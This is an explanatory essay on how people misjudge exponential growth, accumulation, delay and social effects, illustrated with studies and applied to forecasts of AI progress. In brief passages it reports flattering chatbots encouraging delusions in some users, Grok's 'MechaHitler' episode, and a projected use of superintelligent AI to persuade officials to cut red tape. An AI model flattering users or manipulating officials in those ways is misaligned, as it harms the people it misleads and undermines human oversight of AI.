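| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days to reach 1 million | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days to reach 1 million | 30 | 30 | 21% |

Stating a doubling time raised the median estimate of cases 17-fold, though that estimate was still only a quarter of the right answer. The doubling time probably helped because it makes the calculation easier. Thirty days contain ten three-day doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, whereas hardly anyone can raise 1.26, the equivalent daily growth factor, to the thirtieth power in their head.

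Asking for a date instead of a quantity helped even more, partly because the same misjudgment produces a smaller error when measured in days. If cases double every three days and reach a million on day 30, someone who expects 256,000 by then is about 744,000 cases short, but would expect the millionth case only six days late. Students also underestimated growth less often. The share who did so fell from 90 per cent to 42 per cent when they knew the daily rate, and from 67 per cent to 21 per cent when they knew the doubling time.

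The students also estimated how many infections hand-washing and distancing would prevent in 30 days by slowing growth from 26 to 9 per cent a day. The correct answer was about 985,000, but the median estimate was 8,600 among students given daily rates and 82,000 among those given doubling times. When Schonger and Sele asked how much time the country would gain before reaching a million cases, the medians were 60 and 50 days respectively, and the correct answer was 50. So people who badly underestimate how many infections a precaution prevents can still judge well how much time it gains.

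Knowing about the bias did little to help. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, a second paper on the same experiment, Schonger and Sele (2021) reported how students who had estimated the number of cases judged the other participants' answers. Most others had guessed too low, according to 83 per cent of the students given the daily rate and 91 per cent of those given the doubling time. Most of them had guessed too low themselves. This fits with Levy and Tasoff's finding that people would not pay enough for help, because people can believe that others misjudge exponential growth and still trust their own guesses.

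Graphs only sometimes help people project exponential growth. Levy and Tasoff showed some people a curve of $100 growing over time, and it made no difference to their answers. The type of scale may matter more. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, which people are good at extending. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports an experiment with 122 people during the pandemic. They underestimated most when the graph had an ordinary scale and the epidemic was well advanced. With a logarithmic scale, some of their predictions were close to correct.

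Another option is to invert the series so that it falls instead of rising. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people did considerably better with falling exponential series than with rising ones. Even with falling series, only about a quarter of those who saw the series as numbers gave answers that met the researchers' standard of correctness.

### A worked projection for AI

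The growth of AI's time horizon is the trend that technologists most often accuse the public of missing. METR, which introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

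In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon doubles 3.33 times a year (12 ÷ 3.6), which multiplies it by about 10. If the trend holds, it will be about 270 hours a year later, or nearly seven 40-hour working weeks.

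On this trend, the time horizon grew by 13.5 hours in the latest 3.6 months. Someone who assumes linear growth would expect it to grow by another 13.5 hours every 3.6 months, or 45 hours a year.

| Years ahead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Adding 45 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 1 | 270 hours | 72 hours |
| 2 | 2,700 hours | 117 hours |
| 3 | 28,000 hours | 162 hours |

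METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line did, though the straight line may look like the cautious choice. AI would reach a time horizon of 160 hours, a working month, in about nine months on the exponential trend and in almost three years on the straight line.

At the slower rate in Schonger and Sele's scenario, cases doubled every eight days, or 3.75 times in 30 days, which is slightly more doublings than METR's trend has in a year. Students who knew this doubling time gave a median answer of 15,000 cases, when the right answer was 13,000. In the faster outbreak, cases doubled ten times, equivalent to three years of METR's trend, and the median answer was a quarter of the right one. If people handle AI the way these students handled a disease, those who know the doubling time should forecast one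 year ahead quite well but guess far too low for three years ahead. They would do worse if given a yearly growth rate instead. Tenfold growth in a year is an increase of 900 per cent, which is steeper than any rate Meikle's participants faced.

These figures assume the doubling time stays the same. It might shorten if AI speeds up its own development, or lengthen if chips run short. The projections also depend heavily on which past period is used to estimate the doubling time. At the seven-month doubling time that METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025, 27 hours becomes only about 89 hours in a year.

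The starting figure is also uncertain. METR needs to know how long each task takes a person, but in the task set it introduced in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

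In the projection above, a 10 per cent error in the doubling time would put the result after a year anywhere from 220 to 350 hours. If the starting figure were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the range would be wider, from about 120 to 620 hours. But a factor of 2.3 is only about 1.2 doublings, so AI would reach any given level about four months earlier or later than projected.

The 270 hours are also not equivalent to seven weeks of somebody's job. METR points out that its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and that they take as long as they do partly because the people it times are new to the work. An employee who knows the project would be quicker.

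Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this makes extrapolations from METR's chart badly misleading. Naam compared them with OpenAI's and Google's data on the work AI does inside those companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, someone who projected METR's curve correctly would still be wrong about how much office work AI can take over.

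Experts who are comfortable with exponentials disagree mainly about such inputs. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra added a little in case growth had sped up. In February METR estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. By March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) had raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is based on new, harder tasks, so it is only roughly comparable, but it is much closer to Cotra's January forecast than to the March one.

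## Understanding accumulation, delay and feedback

Extending METR's curve gives a reliable forecast only if whatever drives the curve continues as before. To judge whether it will, a person needs a model of the process behind it, including what accumulates, which effects are delayed, and what speeds itself up or slows itself down. People get good at this when they can see the results, as a driver does within seconds of braking too late. Nobody gets that practice with the atmosphere, a national debt or an AI company's research programme, so people have to work out in their heads what these will do.

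A stock is an accumulated amount, such as the water in a bath, and flows are the rates at which it fills and drains. Feedback occurs when the result of a process changes that process's later speed or direction. Compound interest is a feedback that speeds up growth. A thermostat limits warming by switching the heating off when the room is warm.

### A stock that rises while its inflow falls

Suppose a tank holds 100 units of water and loses 5 units a month. In the first month 10 units flow in, and the inflow then drops by one unit a month until it reaches 6.

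| Month | Inflow | Outflow | Change | True stock | Stock if it followed the inflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | +5 | 105 | 105 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | +4 | 109 | 94.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | +3 | 112 | 84 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | +2 | 114 | 73.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | +1 | 115 | 63 |

The inflow falls by 40 per cent, yet the tank gains water every month. The last column shows the common mistake of assuming that the stock must also fall by 40 per cent. If the inflow kept dropping by a unit a month, the level would start to fall in month 7 and return to 100 only in month 11, when the inflow reached zero. The US national debt works the same way. The yearly deficit adds to it, so a smaller deficit slows its growth, and only a surplus reduces it.

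### The department store problem

Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation*, gave a problem of this kind to 173 graduate students, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). All had studied calculus, and 71 per cent had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They saw a graph with one line for the number of people entering a department store each minute and another for the number leaving. Almost all could say when the most people entered (96 per cent) and left (95 per cent), but only 44 per cent could say when the store was fullest, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest.

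Neither question needs arithmetic. More people entered than left until minute 13, and more left than entered after that, so the store was fullest when the lines crossed. It was emptiest at the end, because the later losses were clearly larger than the earlier gains. The most common wrong answer to the first question, which 29 per cent gave, was minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. The store was filling fastest then, but it kept filling for another five minutes.

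Cronin and colleagues call this mistake the correlation heuristic, because people expect a stock to have the same shape as its flows. To test this directly, they asked another 282 students to draw the number of people in the store from graphs of arrivals and departures. Forty-six per cent drew the wrong shape, and 71 per cent of the wrong drawings copied the shape of the arrivals or of the difference between arrivals and departures. The error rate ranged from 17 per cent, when both flows were constant, to 81 per cent, when arrivals followed an S-curve.

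The shortcut does work in one case, when the net inflow grows exponentially, because the stock then grows exponentially too. Someone who has dealt only with exponential trends could therefore rely on the shortcut for years and go wrong only when growth slows.

### Poor reasoning or a confusing graph?

Cronin and colleagues changed the problem to test whether the students understood accumulation but failed for any of several other reasons, such as a confusing graph or too little effort. Success rates can be compared only within a university, because groups at different universities differed in age and training.

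| Group | Version of the problem | People | Fullest: correct | Emptiest: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Original line graph | 173 | 44% | 31% |
| MIT | Simpler line graph | 63 | 52% | 41% |
| MIT | Bar graph | 64 | 69% | 55% |
| MIT | Table of numbers | 78 | 54% | 45% |
| MIT | Numbers in sentences | 59 | 47% | 42% |
| Carnegie Mellon | Store | 18 | 22% | 17% |
| Carnegie Mellon | Water in a bathtub | 13 | 23% | 31% |
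| Carnegie Mellon | Distance between two cars | 16 | 38% | 31% |
| George Mason | No incentive | 37 | 19% | 22% |
| George Mason | Could leave early if correct | 32 | 16% | 13% |

None of the changes made a statistically significant difference. The bathtub result is the most surprising because filling a bath is so familiar, but that group had 13 people, so even a large improvement could have gone undetected.

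The George Mason students who could leave early were also told which of their answers were wrong and could try again for up to an hour. After six attempts, 81 per cent had found the fullest minute and 84 per cent the emptiest, and the rest never did. These figures may overstate how much the students learned, because the graph had only a few conspicuous points and a persistent student could have found the answers by elimination.

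Other researchers blame the format of the problems. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format* found that most participants answered correctly when such problems were presented verbally. Cronin and colleagues also tested a version in sentences, but it was a list of 24 numbers put into words, which is hardly easier to follow than a graph, so their result does not necessarily contradict this.

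Among the students who got the fullest minute wrong, 44 per cent of those given a line graph chose the peak of the net inflow, compared with 3 per cent of those given a table and 6 per cent of those given sentences. Students given a table or sentences had no visible peak to copy and rarely made this mistake, but they didn't get more answers right. About half of the mistaken students in each of these two groups said that nobody could tell from the information given. So the line graph helps to explain which mistake students made, but not why they got the answer wrong.

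A practice problem suggests that each side is right about some people. Cronin and colleagues told 37 undergraduates that a store started empty and that each minute 10 people entered and 5 left, then asked them how many people were inside after each of the first five minutes. Eighteen got it wrong, and most of these wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. None of the 18 could then use a simple graph to find the minute when the store was fullest, and it is hard to blame the graph's format for that. Of the 19 who got the practice problem right, 53 per cent found the fullest minute. The rest had just shown that they could keep a running total but failed to do so on the next page, so a clearer question might well have helped them.

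### Carbon dioxide and the cost of waiting

The same mistake matters more when the stock is carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (Sterman and Booth Sweeney, 2007) studied how 212 graduate students understood the relationship between emissions and concentrations. At the time, people were emitting greenhouse gases about twice as fast as natural processes removed them. If removal stayed the same, emissions would have had to fall by about half just to stop the concentration from rising.

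Most of the students failed to see this. According to Cronin and colleagues' summary of this research, the vast majority of adults tested believed that concentrations follow the same pattern as emissions. Participants concluded that the concentration could level off while emissions still exceeded removal, which is like saying a bath will never overflow even though it fills faster than it drains.

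People also misjudge delays. In an earlier study by Sterman and Booth Sweeney, many participants thought that temperature responds to emissions at once, and would peak and fall as soon as emissions did. Anyone who believes this has a good reason to wait, because they can expect to undo any serious damage quickly. Sterman and Booth Sweeney argue that such beliefs support a "wait and see" policy. That is plausible, but people who misjudge how temperature responds may still want emissions cut, and understanding the response doesn't stop someone from thinking the cuts too expensive.

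Officials with a deadline can also misjudge delays. *Learning How Accumulation Works* gives the example of Beijing's authorities, who underestimated how long the city's pollution would take to clear before the 2008 Olympics.

### Running a town or a tribe

A town has hundreds of stocks and flows that affect one another, whereas a department store has one stock and two flows. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner had noticed that people who write to newspapers about politics tend to think they could do better than the politicians if given the chance, so he let people try. *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* ("Thinking and Acting in Uncertainty and Complexity"; Dörner, 1983) describes a computer simulation of Lohhausen, a small Central European town that each player governed for up to ten simulated years. Players learned that many young people had no work, the swimming pool needed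 new tiles and the transport links were poor. They asked questions and made decisions without a list of options, and the computer calculated the effects on the town's capital, production, unemployment, housing and general satisfaction.

Some players did well and others ruined the town, and Dörner compared the best with the worst. The best set clear priorities and kept to them from session to session. They made more decisions, backed each main measure with several supporting ones, and questioned their own methods more often. The worst dropped each problem as soon as a more conspicuous one came up, or became absorbed in details. Under pressure, players who did badly in such simulations were also more likely to turn aggressive or avoid the task. Some threatened workers with execution for "sabotage" when a factory's output fell, and others developed headaches or missed appointments. Neither intelligence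 nor education explained the difference between good and bad players.

These comparisons don't establish whether jumping between problems causes failure. A player whose town is falling apart has more emergencies to deal with, so the jumping may be partly a result of failure. Comparing only players at the extremes also makes the difference look larger than it would be among ordinary players.

In *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, Dörner and Güss (2022) collected mistakes from three later simulations. In one, players spend 20 simulated years as aid workers with the Moros, a small cattle-herding tribe in the Sahel. Seventy-five managers from Germany and Austria played either this simulation or a business one, and 114 German and American students also played the Sahel simulation. Three of the mistakes show how people misjudge accumulation, delay and feedback.

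One team drilled deep wells and hired a company to spray insecticide against the tsetse fly, which carries a cattle disease. The herd grew until it had eaten all the grass, and the pasture could not recover. Each measure worked as intended, but together they removed the limits that had kept the herd small enough for the land to support.

Another team stopped spraying insecticide because it seemed useless after the number of flies rose from 30,000 to 30,500 in a year. The spraying had been killing flies almost as fast as they bred, and when it stopped, the flies multiplied, with catastrophic losses of cattle. A precaution that holds a stock steady can seem to do nothing.

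A third team reasoned that if herds grow by 25 per cent a year and the tribe slaughters 150 animals, a herd of 1,000 would produce 250 calves, more than enough to replace them. They sold the rest of the herd and made good money at first. But young animals don't breed, some died of disease, and the growing tribe ate more meat. The herd shrank steeply, and the team had to spend heavily to buy it back up to the roughly 2,800 animals the tribe needed.

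In a faster simulation, 535 students in five countries had to protect towns from forest fires. Players commonly saw no fire at the start and decided to wait. But the fire engines moved slowly and fires spread fast, so players needed to send the engines out before anything was burning.

Dörner and Güss watched players and took notes, as ethnographers do, but did not count how often each mistake occurred. Their examples therefore show that intelligent people make these mistakes, but not how many do. They attributed most of the mistakes to a wish to feel competent, but the study did not test this interpretation. Players also had to act within the designers' model of the world. If someone proposed bringing tourists to the Sahel or asking the United Nations for money, the experimenter found a plausible reason to refuse.

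### Believing that one understands

People might take more care with such processes if they knew how little they understood them. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's belief that they understand how something works in more detail than they do. In the usual test, people rate their understanding of something ordinary, such as a zipper or a speedometer, try to explain how it works, and then rate their understanding again. The second rating is typically lower.

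Later studies still find that people rate their knowledge of something lower after trying to explain it, but the reason is now in doubt. Researchers had assumed that the attempt exposes particular gaps, such as not knowing what the slider of a zipper does to the teeth. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered studies in which people explained one thing and rated their knowledge of others. After trying to explain how a zipper works, people also lowered their ratings of how well they understood how snow forms. Gaps in their knowledge of zippers can't explain that, so failing to explain one thing may make people more modest about their knowledge in general.

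In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues made the more ambitious claim that people take less extreme political positions after trying to explain how a policy would work. Crawford and Ruscio repeated the experiments with groups of 306, 405 and 343 people and found none of the key effects (*Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, 2021). FORRT's register of replications lists a second failure, from 2023, in its entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. Asking people to explain something can lower their opinion of their own knowledge, but there is little reason to expect it to change which policies they support.

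### When AI speeds up AI research

The most important feedback in the AI warnings, and the one Williams puts first, is that AI systems do more and more of the work of building better AI systems. Extending a curve at a fixed doubling time leaves this out, because the feedback would shorten the doubling time. Suppose AI's time horizon now doubles in 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes either 10 per cent less time or 10 per cent more than the one before. The 10 per cent is invented, but it shows how much depends on the feedback.

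| Each doubling takes | Growth after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 8-fold | 41-fold | 150-fold |
| The same time | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 10% less than the last | 14-fold | 1,400-fold | No finite answer |

After one year the three cases are so close that measurement error could hide the difference. After two years the fastest is 34 times ahead of the slowest. In the last row each doubling takes less time than the one before, so any number of doublings fits within 36 months. The formula therefore gives unlimited growth as the end of year three approaches. Nothing real grows infinitely, so some limit must break the pattern before then, but the formula doesn't show when.

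The limit might come from the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up, perhaps waiting for chips or for long experiments to finish. If AI did half the work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. If it did 90 per cent instantly, research would go ten times as fast. So two people who both understand the feedback can still disagree widely about its effect.

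Delay matters because safety measures take time to build. If a safeguard takes a year to develop and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, time horizons will grow tenfold before it is ready. If the doubling time shortens as in the last row, they will grow 14-fold. A developer who waits for clear signs of danger before starting is in much the same position as the player who kept the fire engines parked.

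We don't know whether lay people miss these points about AI, because no experiment appears to have asked them to project AI progress with the feedback included, or to judge how long a safeguard would take to build. The closest evidence is from studies of shops, carbon dioxide and simulated cattle, and much of it comes from students at leading universities. If engineering graduates at MIT misjudge how many people are in a shop, the public is unlikely to do much better with AI research. But many of the people who build AI and warn about it have the same training as those graduates, and they may make the same mistakes.

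## Working out what a new capability does to society

Someone could know exactly how well AI will perform in 2035 and still have little idea what life will be like then. They would also need to know who will use AI and for what, how schools, firms and governments will respond, and what those responses will lead to. Forecasters call these later consequences second-order effects. For example, if self-driving cars let people work on the way to the office, some will move further out, and the shops near their old homes may close.

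In 1968 a group of experts published predictions about the year 2018. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes the historian Jill Lepore, who judged that most of the machines people expected now exist, but that most have had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated in 1968". One contributor, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, foresaw that pictures, text and the remote control of computers would travel over networks almost as widely as telephone calls, but admitted that he could not guess what this would do to the world.

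Forecasts of AI have gone wrong in the same way. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, published a forecast of the years up to 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that those about social effects did not even get the direction right overall. They are Kokotajlo's opponents in the debate about AI, but they add that he conceded the point. They also note that AI companions, and the delusions that flattering chatbots seem to encourage in some users, surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened.

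### What people expected of the telephone

In *Forecasting the Telephone*, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool (1982) compared predictions of the telephone's effects on society with what actually happened. By then, those effects had had a century to appear.

In 1876 anyone at a demonstration could hear what the telephone did, but its value was much less clear. Late that year William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, turned down the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's patents for $100,000. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) points out how good Orton's position looked. Western Union had more than 7,000 offices and carried nearly 20 million messages that year, over four times as many as a decade earlier. Elisha Gray understood the telephone as well as anyone and came within hours of beating Bell to the Patent Office, but in 1875 he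 had written that the "talking telegraph" had no commercial value at present.

People who did see value in the telephone often expected it to be used for broadcasting, as radio later was. Bell impressed the judges at the 1876 centennial exhibition in Philadelphia by reciting Hamlet's soliloquy over the telephone. In 1893 the entrepreneur Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary, which eventually offered more than 6,000 subscribers news, share prices, concerts and lectures. Radio later did the same job better, so a forecaster in 1893 would have had to foresee radio to know that broadcasting by telephone would not last.

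Bell's 1878 letter to investors was more accurate. It described a central exchange that could connect homes, shops and factories with one another. But the companies that built those exchanges misjudged what their customers wanted. *America Calling*, Fischer's history of the telephone in three Californian communities, found that women were especially keen users. The industry at first vigorously discouraged this, but later promoted it wholeheartedly.

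Other people also adapted to the telephone. Western Union soon changed its mind and set up its own telephone business, then gave it up in 1879 to settle a patent dispute with Bell's company. Some journalists and reformers predicted that the telephone would defeat crime because people could call the police at once. They had thought about how the police would use it, but illegal bookmakers were soon using it to take bets.

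The effect on cities was even harder to foresee, because the telephone had what the geographer Jean Gottmann called a "dual impact" on offices (quoted in Moss 1998, *Technology and Cities*). Managers who could telephone the factory no longer had to work beside it, which also let firms gather their offices in business districts. In 1908 John Carty, the chief engineer of the telephone company AT&T, argued that skyscrapers depended on the telephone, since without it the lifts needed for messengers would leave little room for offices. Someone who reasoned only that the telephone made distance matter less would have predicted that offices would scatter.

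People made the same prediction about computers. Moss quoted the writer George Gilder, who declared in 1995 that "we are headed for the death of cities". Moss replied that such forecasters assume that people work more efficiently by computer than in person, that they care little about company at work, and that the setting makes no difference. The number of conventions in the United States rose by 11 per cent between 1992 and 1995, partly because of all the meetings about information technology. The economists Jess Gaspar and Edward Glaeser had suggested that electronic contact leads to more meetings, because it helps people start relationships that they then pursue face to face.

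Even people who live through such changes may not notice them. Pounds (1926), in *Consequences of the Telephone*, credited the telephone with bringing millions of farm families out of isolation, but suspected that Americans had watched this happen without thinking about its social consequences.

These stories do not show how often forecasts of social effects fail, because writers choose the most entertaining failures. It can also be hard to tell whether a forecast was right. Steel frames and lifts, as well as telephones, made skyscrapers possible, and nobody can check how tall the buildings would have been without telephones. Pool thought that explaining the past was nearly as hard as predicting the future.

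Pool was realistic about his own forecasts too. Etheredge (1997), in *What Next?*, recalls his example of an analyst who gives two outcomes a probability of 30 per cent each and a third 40 per cent. The analyst should predict the third but also expect to be wrong, since the other two have a combined probability of 60 per cent. If a forecast depends on three independent choices of this kind, even the most likely story has only a 6 per cent chance of coming true. Pool expected politics to become less ideological and more guided by evidence, and Etheredge says the rise of Ronald Reagan and Newt Gingrich was completely unexpected.

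### Cultural lag

In *Social Change* (1922), the sociologist William Ogburn introduced the idea of cultural lag. He argued that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different speeds. Technology usually changes first, and laws, customs and organisations fit it badly until they catch up. His main example was industrial accidents. Factory machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, but most of them still had to sue their employer and prove that the employer was at fault. States did not begin to pass effective compensation laws until around 1910.

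Roads for cars also came late, even though people expected the car to succeed. Flink (2010), in *Car Culture*, found that by 1903 it was commonplace to believe that cars would soon replace horses. Albert Pope, the leading American maker of bicycles and cars, had predicted in 1900 that the car would in time be "the universal means of transportation". That year American factories made 4,000 cars, and according to American Heritage the country had only about 200 miles of paved road outside its cities. By 1910 factories were making 187,000 cars a year, but builders had started on the first limited-access highway, in New York, only in 1907. American governments had spent more than a billion dollars on making roads fit for cars by 1924, according to Literary Hub, but Congress did not pass the act that paid for the interstate highways until 1956. Pope was right about the car, but nobody could have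 worked out from that when lorries would overtake trains in long-distance transport, because the timing depended on the highways.

However, a social change sometimes begins before the technology associated with it. Suburbs are among the best-known effects of the car, but according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automobile Age* (1986), 118 commuter trains a day already served Boston in 1848, and trolleys later carried middle-class families to "streetcar suburbs". Many Americans wanted to live outside the city before they could drive there. In 1906, a writer in Popular Science Monthly correctly predicted an age of decentralisation but expected electricity to bring it about, when the cause was largely the car.

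Another weakness of Ogburn's idea is that we can't say an institution lags without knowing what it ought to look like once it has caught up. Most people would now agree on how institutions should treat injured workers. But a town that refuses to widen its roads may be slow to adapt to cars, or it may have decided that it wants fewer of them.

Cultural lag also makes it hard to say whether slow institutions will make a technology safer. If a technology needs an institution's approval, as a new drug does, a slow institution delays both the benefits and the harm. But if people can use it without approval, as factory owners did with their machines, the harm begins at once and the protection comes decades later. Much of the dispute about AI is over which of these cases AI resembles.

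### Expecting the future to resemble the present

People may also underestimate social change because they expect life to go on much as it is. The best-known evidence concerns how people see themselves. *The End of History Illusion* (2013), by the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In one, 7,519 people filled in a short personality questionnaire. Some then answered it again as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they thought they would in ten years' time. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered, so 30-year-olds, for example, expected to change less over the next decade than 40-year-olds said they had over the last one.

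In a smaller study, 170 people said how much they would pay for a concert. Those asked about seeing their current favourite band in ten years offered $129 on average. Those asked about seeing their favourite band from ten years ago perform today offered $80. People seemed to know that tastes fade, but not to expect their current tastes to fade too.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected that the personality result could arise without any illusion. Suppose that over ten years half of people move up a point on a seven-point scale, the other half move down a point, and nobody can tell in advance which way they will go. Each person's best guess is then no change, yet ten years later everyone will report a change of one point. Likewise, a person who expects AI to cause an upheaval, but has no idea what kind, may describe a 2035 that looks much like today. The objection does not apply to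 the concert result, but the payments in that study were hypothetical, and a result about favourite bands is weak evidence about how people forecast the future of work.

Another possible explanation is that people picture the distant future too vaguely. According to psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory, people think about distant events abstractly and near ones in concrete detail. In one experiment, participants imagined an event such as a camping trip, either soon or much later, and sorted 38 objects connected with it into groups. Those who imagined the distant event made fewer, broader groups. Similarly, someone might picture AI's effects in ten years as "disruption" and its effects next month as a particular colleague losing her job.

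Courtney Soderberg and colleagues reviewed 267 experiments on the theory in 2015 and found a reliable, medium-sized effect. But studies that find an effect are easier to publish. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) adjusted the same body of research for this bias and concluded that the research substantially overstated both the evidence for the effect and its size. Even if the theory is right, it does not imply that people underestimate distant change, because an abstract picture of the future can be too dramatic as easily as too tame.

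Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suspects that people's expectations depend on when they live. Shlegeris got the impression from reading history that people between 1900 and the 1970s thought a radically different future, better or worse, was much more likely than educated Americans do today. After the First World War, politicians seriously discussed banning war. The economist John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Bertrand Russell speculated that people would work far fewer hours, and Winston Churchill pressed the British government to convert the navy from coal to oil. Educated Americans today seem to Shlegeris to consider such expectations naive.

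Shlegeris explains this by saying that the world used to change more visibly. Someone who was 50 in 1945 had seen old empires collapse, communism arise, and cars and radio become ordinary. More recent changes such as the internet and smartphones are easier to ignore. He thinks people then might have believed claims about transformative AI more readily.

Shlegeris's claim is an impression, and it compares famous thinkers of the past with the general mood today. People who replied to him pointed out that plenty of Americans now expect climate catastrophe or the end of democracy. One suggested that the country had simply grown older, with the median age rising from about 30 in 1980 to 39 now. But if Shlegeris is right, people expect continuity because they have experienced it, and that expectation could weaken within a few years if AI began to change daily life as visibly as the car did.

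Expecting continuity is also often sensible. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted "growthers", who extended the curve of Covid cases, with "base-raters", who relied on what usually happens. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes Cowen's remark that most of the world, most of the time, does not change very quickly. The base-raters were wrong about Covid, but their rule could still be a good one for most years.

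### The dispute over AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities keep improving fast. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute divides the process into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models; innovation turns those methods into products; and in adoption, people decide to use the products. The last stage is diffusion, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes as the changes in working processes, organisations, laws and norms that support adoption. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does not necessarily speed up the others.

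In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but because most used it little, it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The study that reported this estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that it saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. If AI became so good that it did that work instantly, it would save at most 3.5 per cent of all working time. If instead it got no better but people used it for half of their working hours, it would save 12.5 per cent. So people who agree on how capable AI will be can still expect very different effects if they disagree about how much, and how soon, people will use it at work.

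Narayanan and Kapoor rely on an earlier review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make high-stakes decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of the systems used simple, decades-old statistical methods. They think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to anticipate how a more complex system will behave. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

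The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied that this evidence concerns the most cautious users, but the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay a supplier and train its doctors, but a doctor who wants ChatGPT's opinion can just ask. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. It also cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

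The group argues that people are careless as well as quick, and cites the chatbot Grok as evidence. In July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owners took it down briefly, and when it came back, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. That was careless, though asking a chatbot to settle an argument is much less risky than letting it choose a patient's treatment.

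In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its effects depend on how much they use it and for what. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day, which Narayanan and Kapoor found depressingly low. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but often for jobs such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

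That 12 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 76 per cent in the AI Futures Project's study. Neither figure measures how often doctors followed the chatbot's advice or whether they checked it first. A doctor who asks AI to look for mistakes in a treatment plan is using it for a clinical decision, but may be making that decision safer.

In the more recent Ipsos survey for Epoch AI, few users relied on AI heavily even on the day they used it most, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of ordinary users. But the AI Futures Project doubts that hours of use are the right measure. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it has changed how they shop, and an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

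The group expects AI to matter mostly through the AI companies, the government and the armed forces, so its main argument does not depend on ordinary users. The companies are skilled at using AI, face little regulation and can adopt a new model as soon as they have it. If AI speeds up AI research enough to produce superintelligence, the companies could use it to get round obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design cannot remove limits that lie outside the AI system. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

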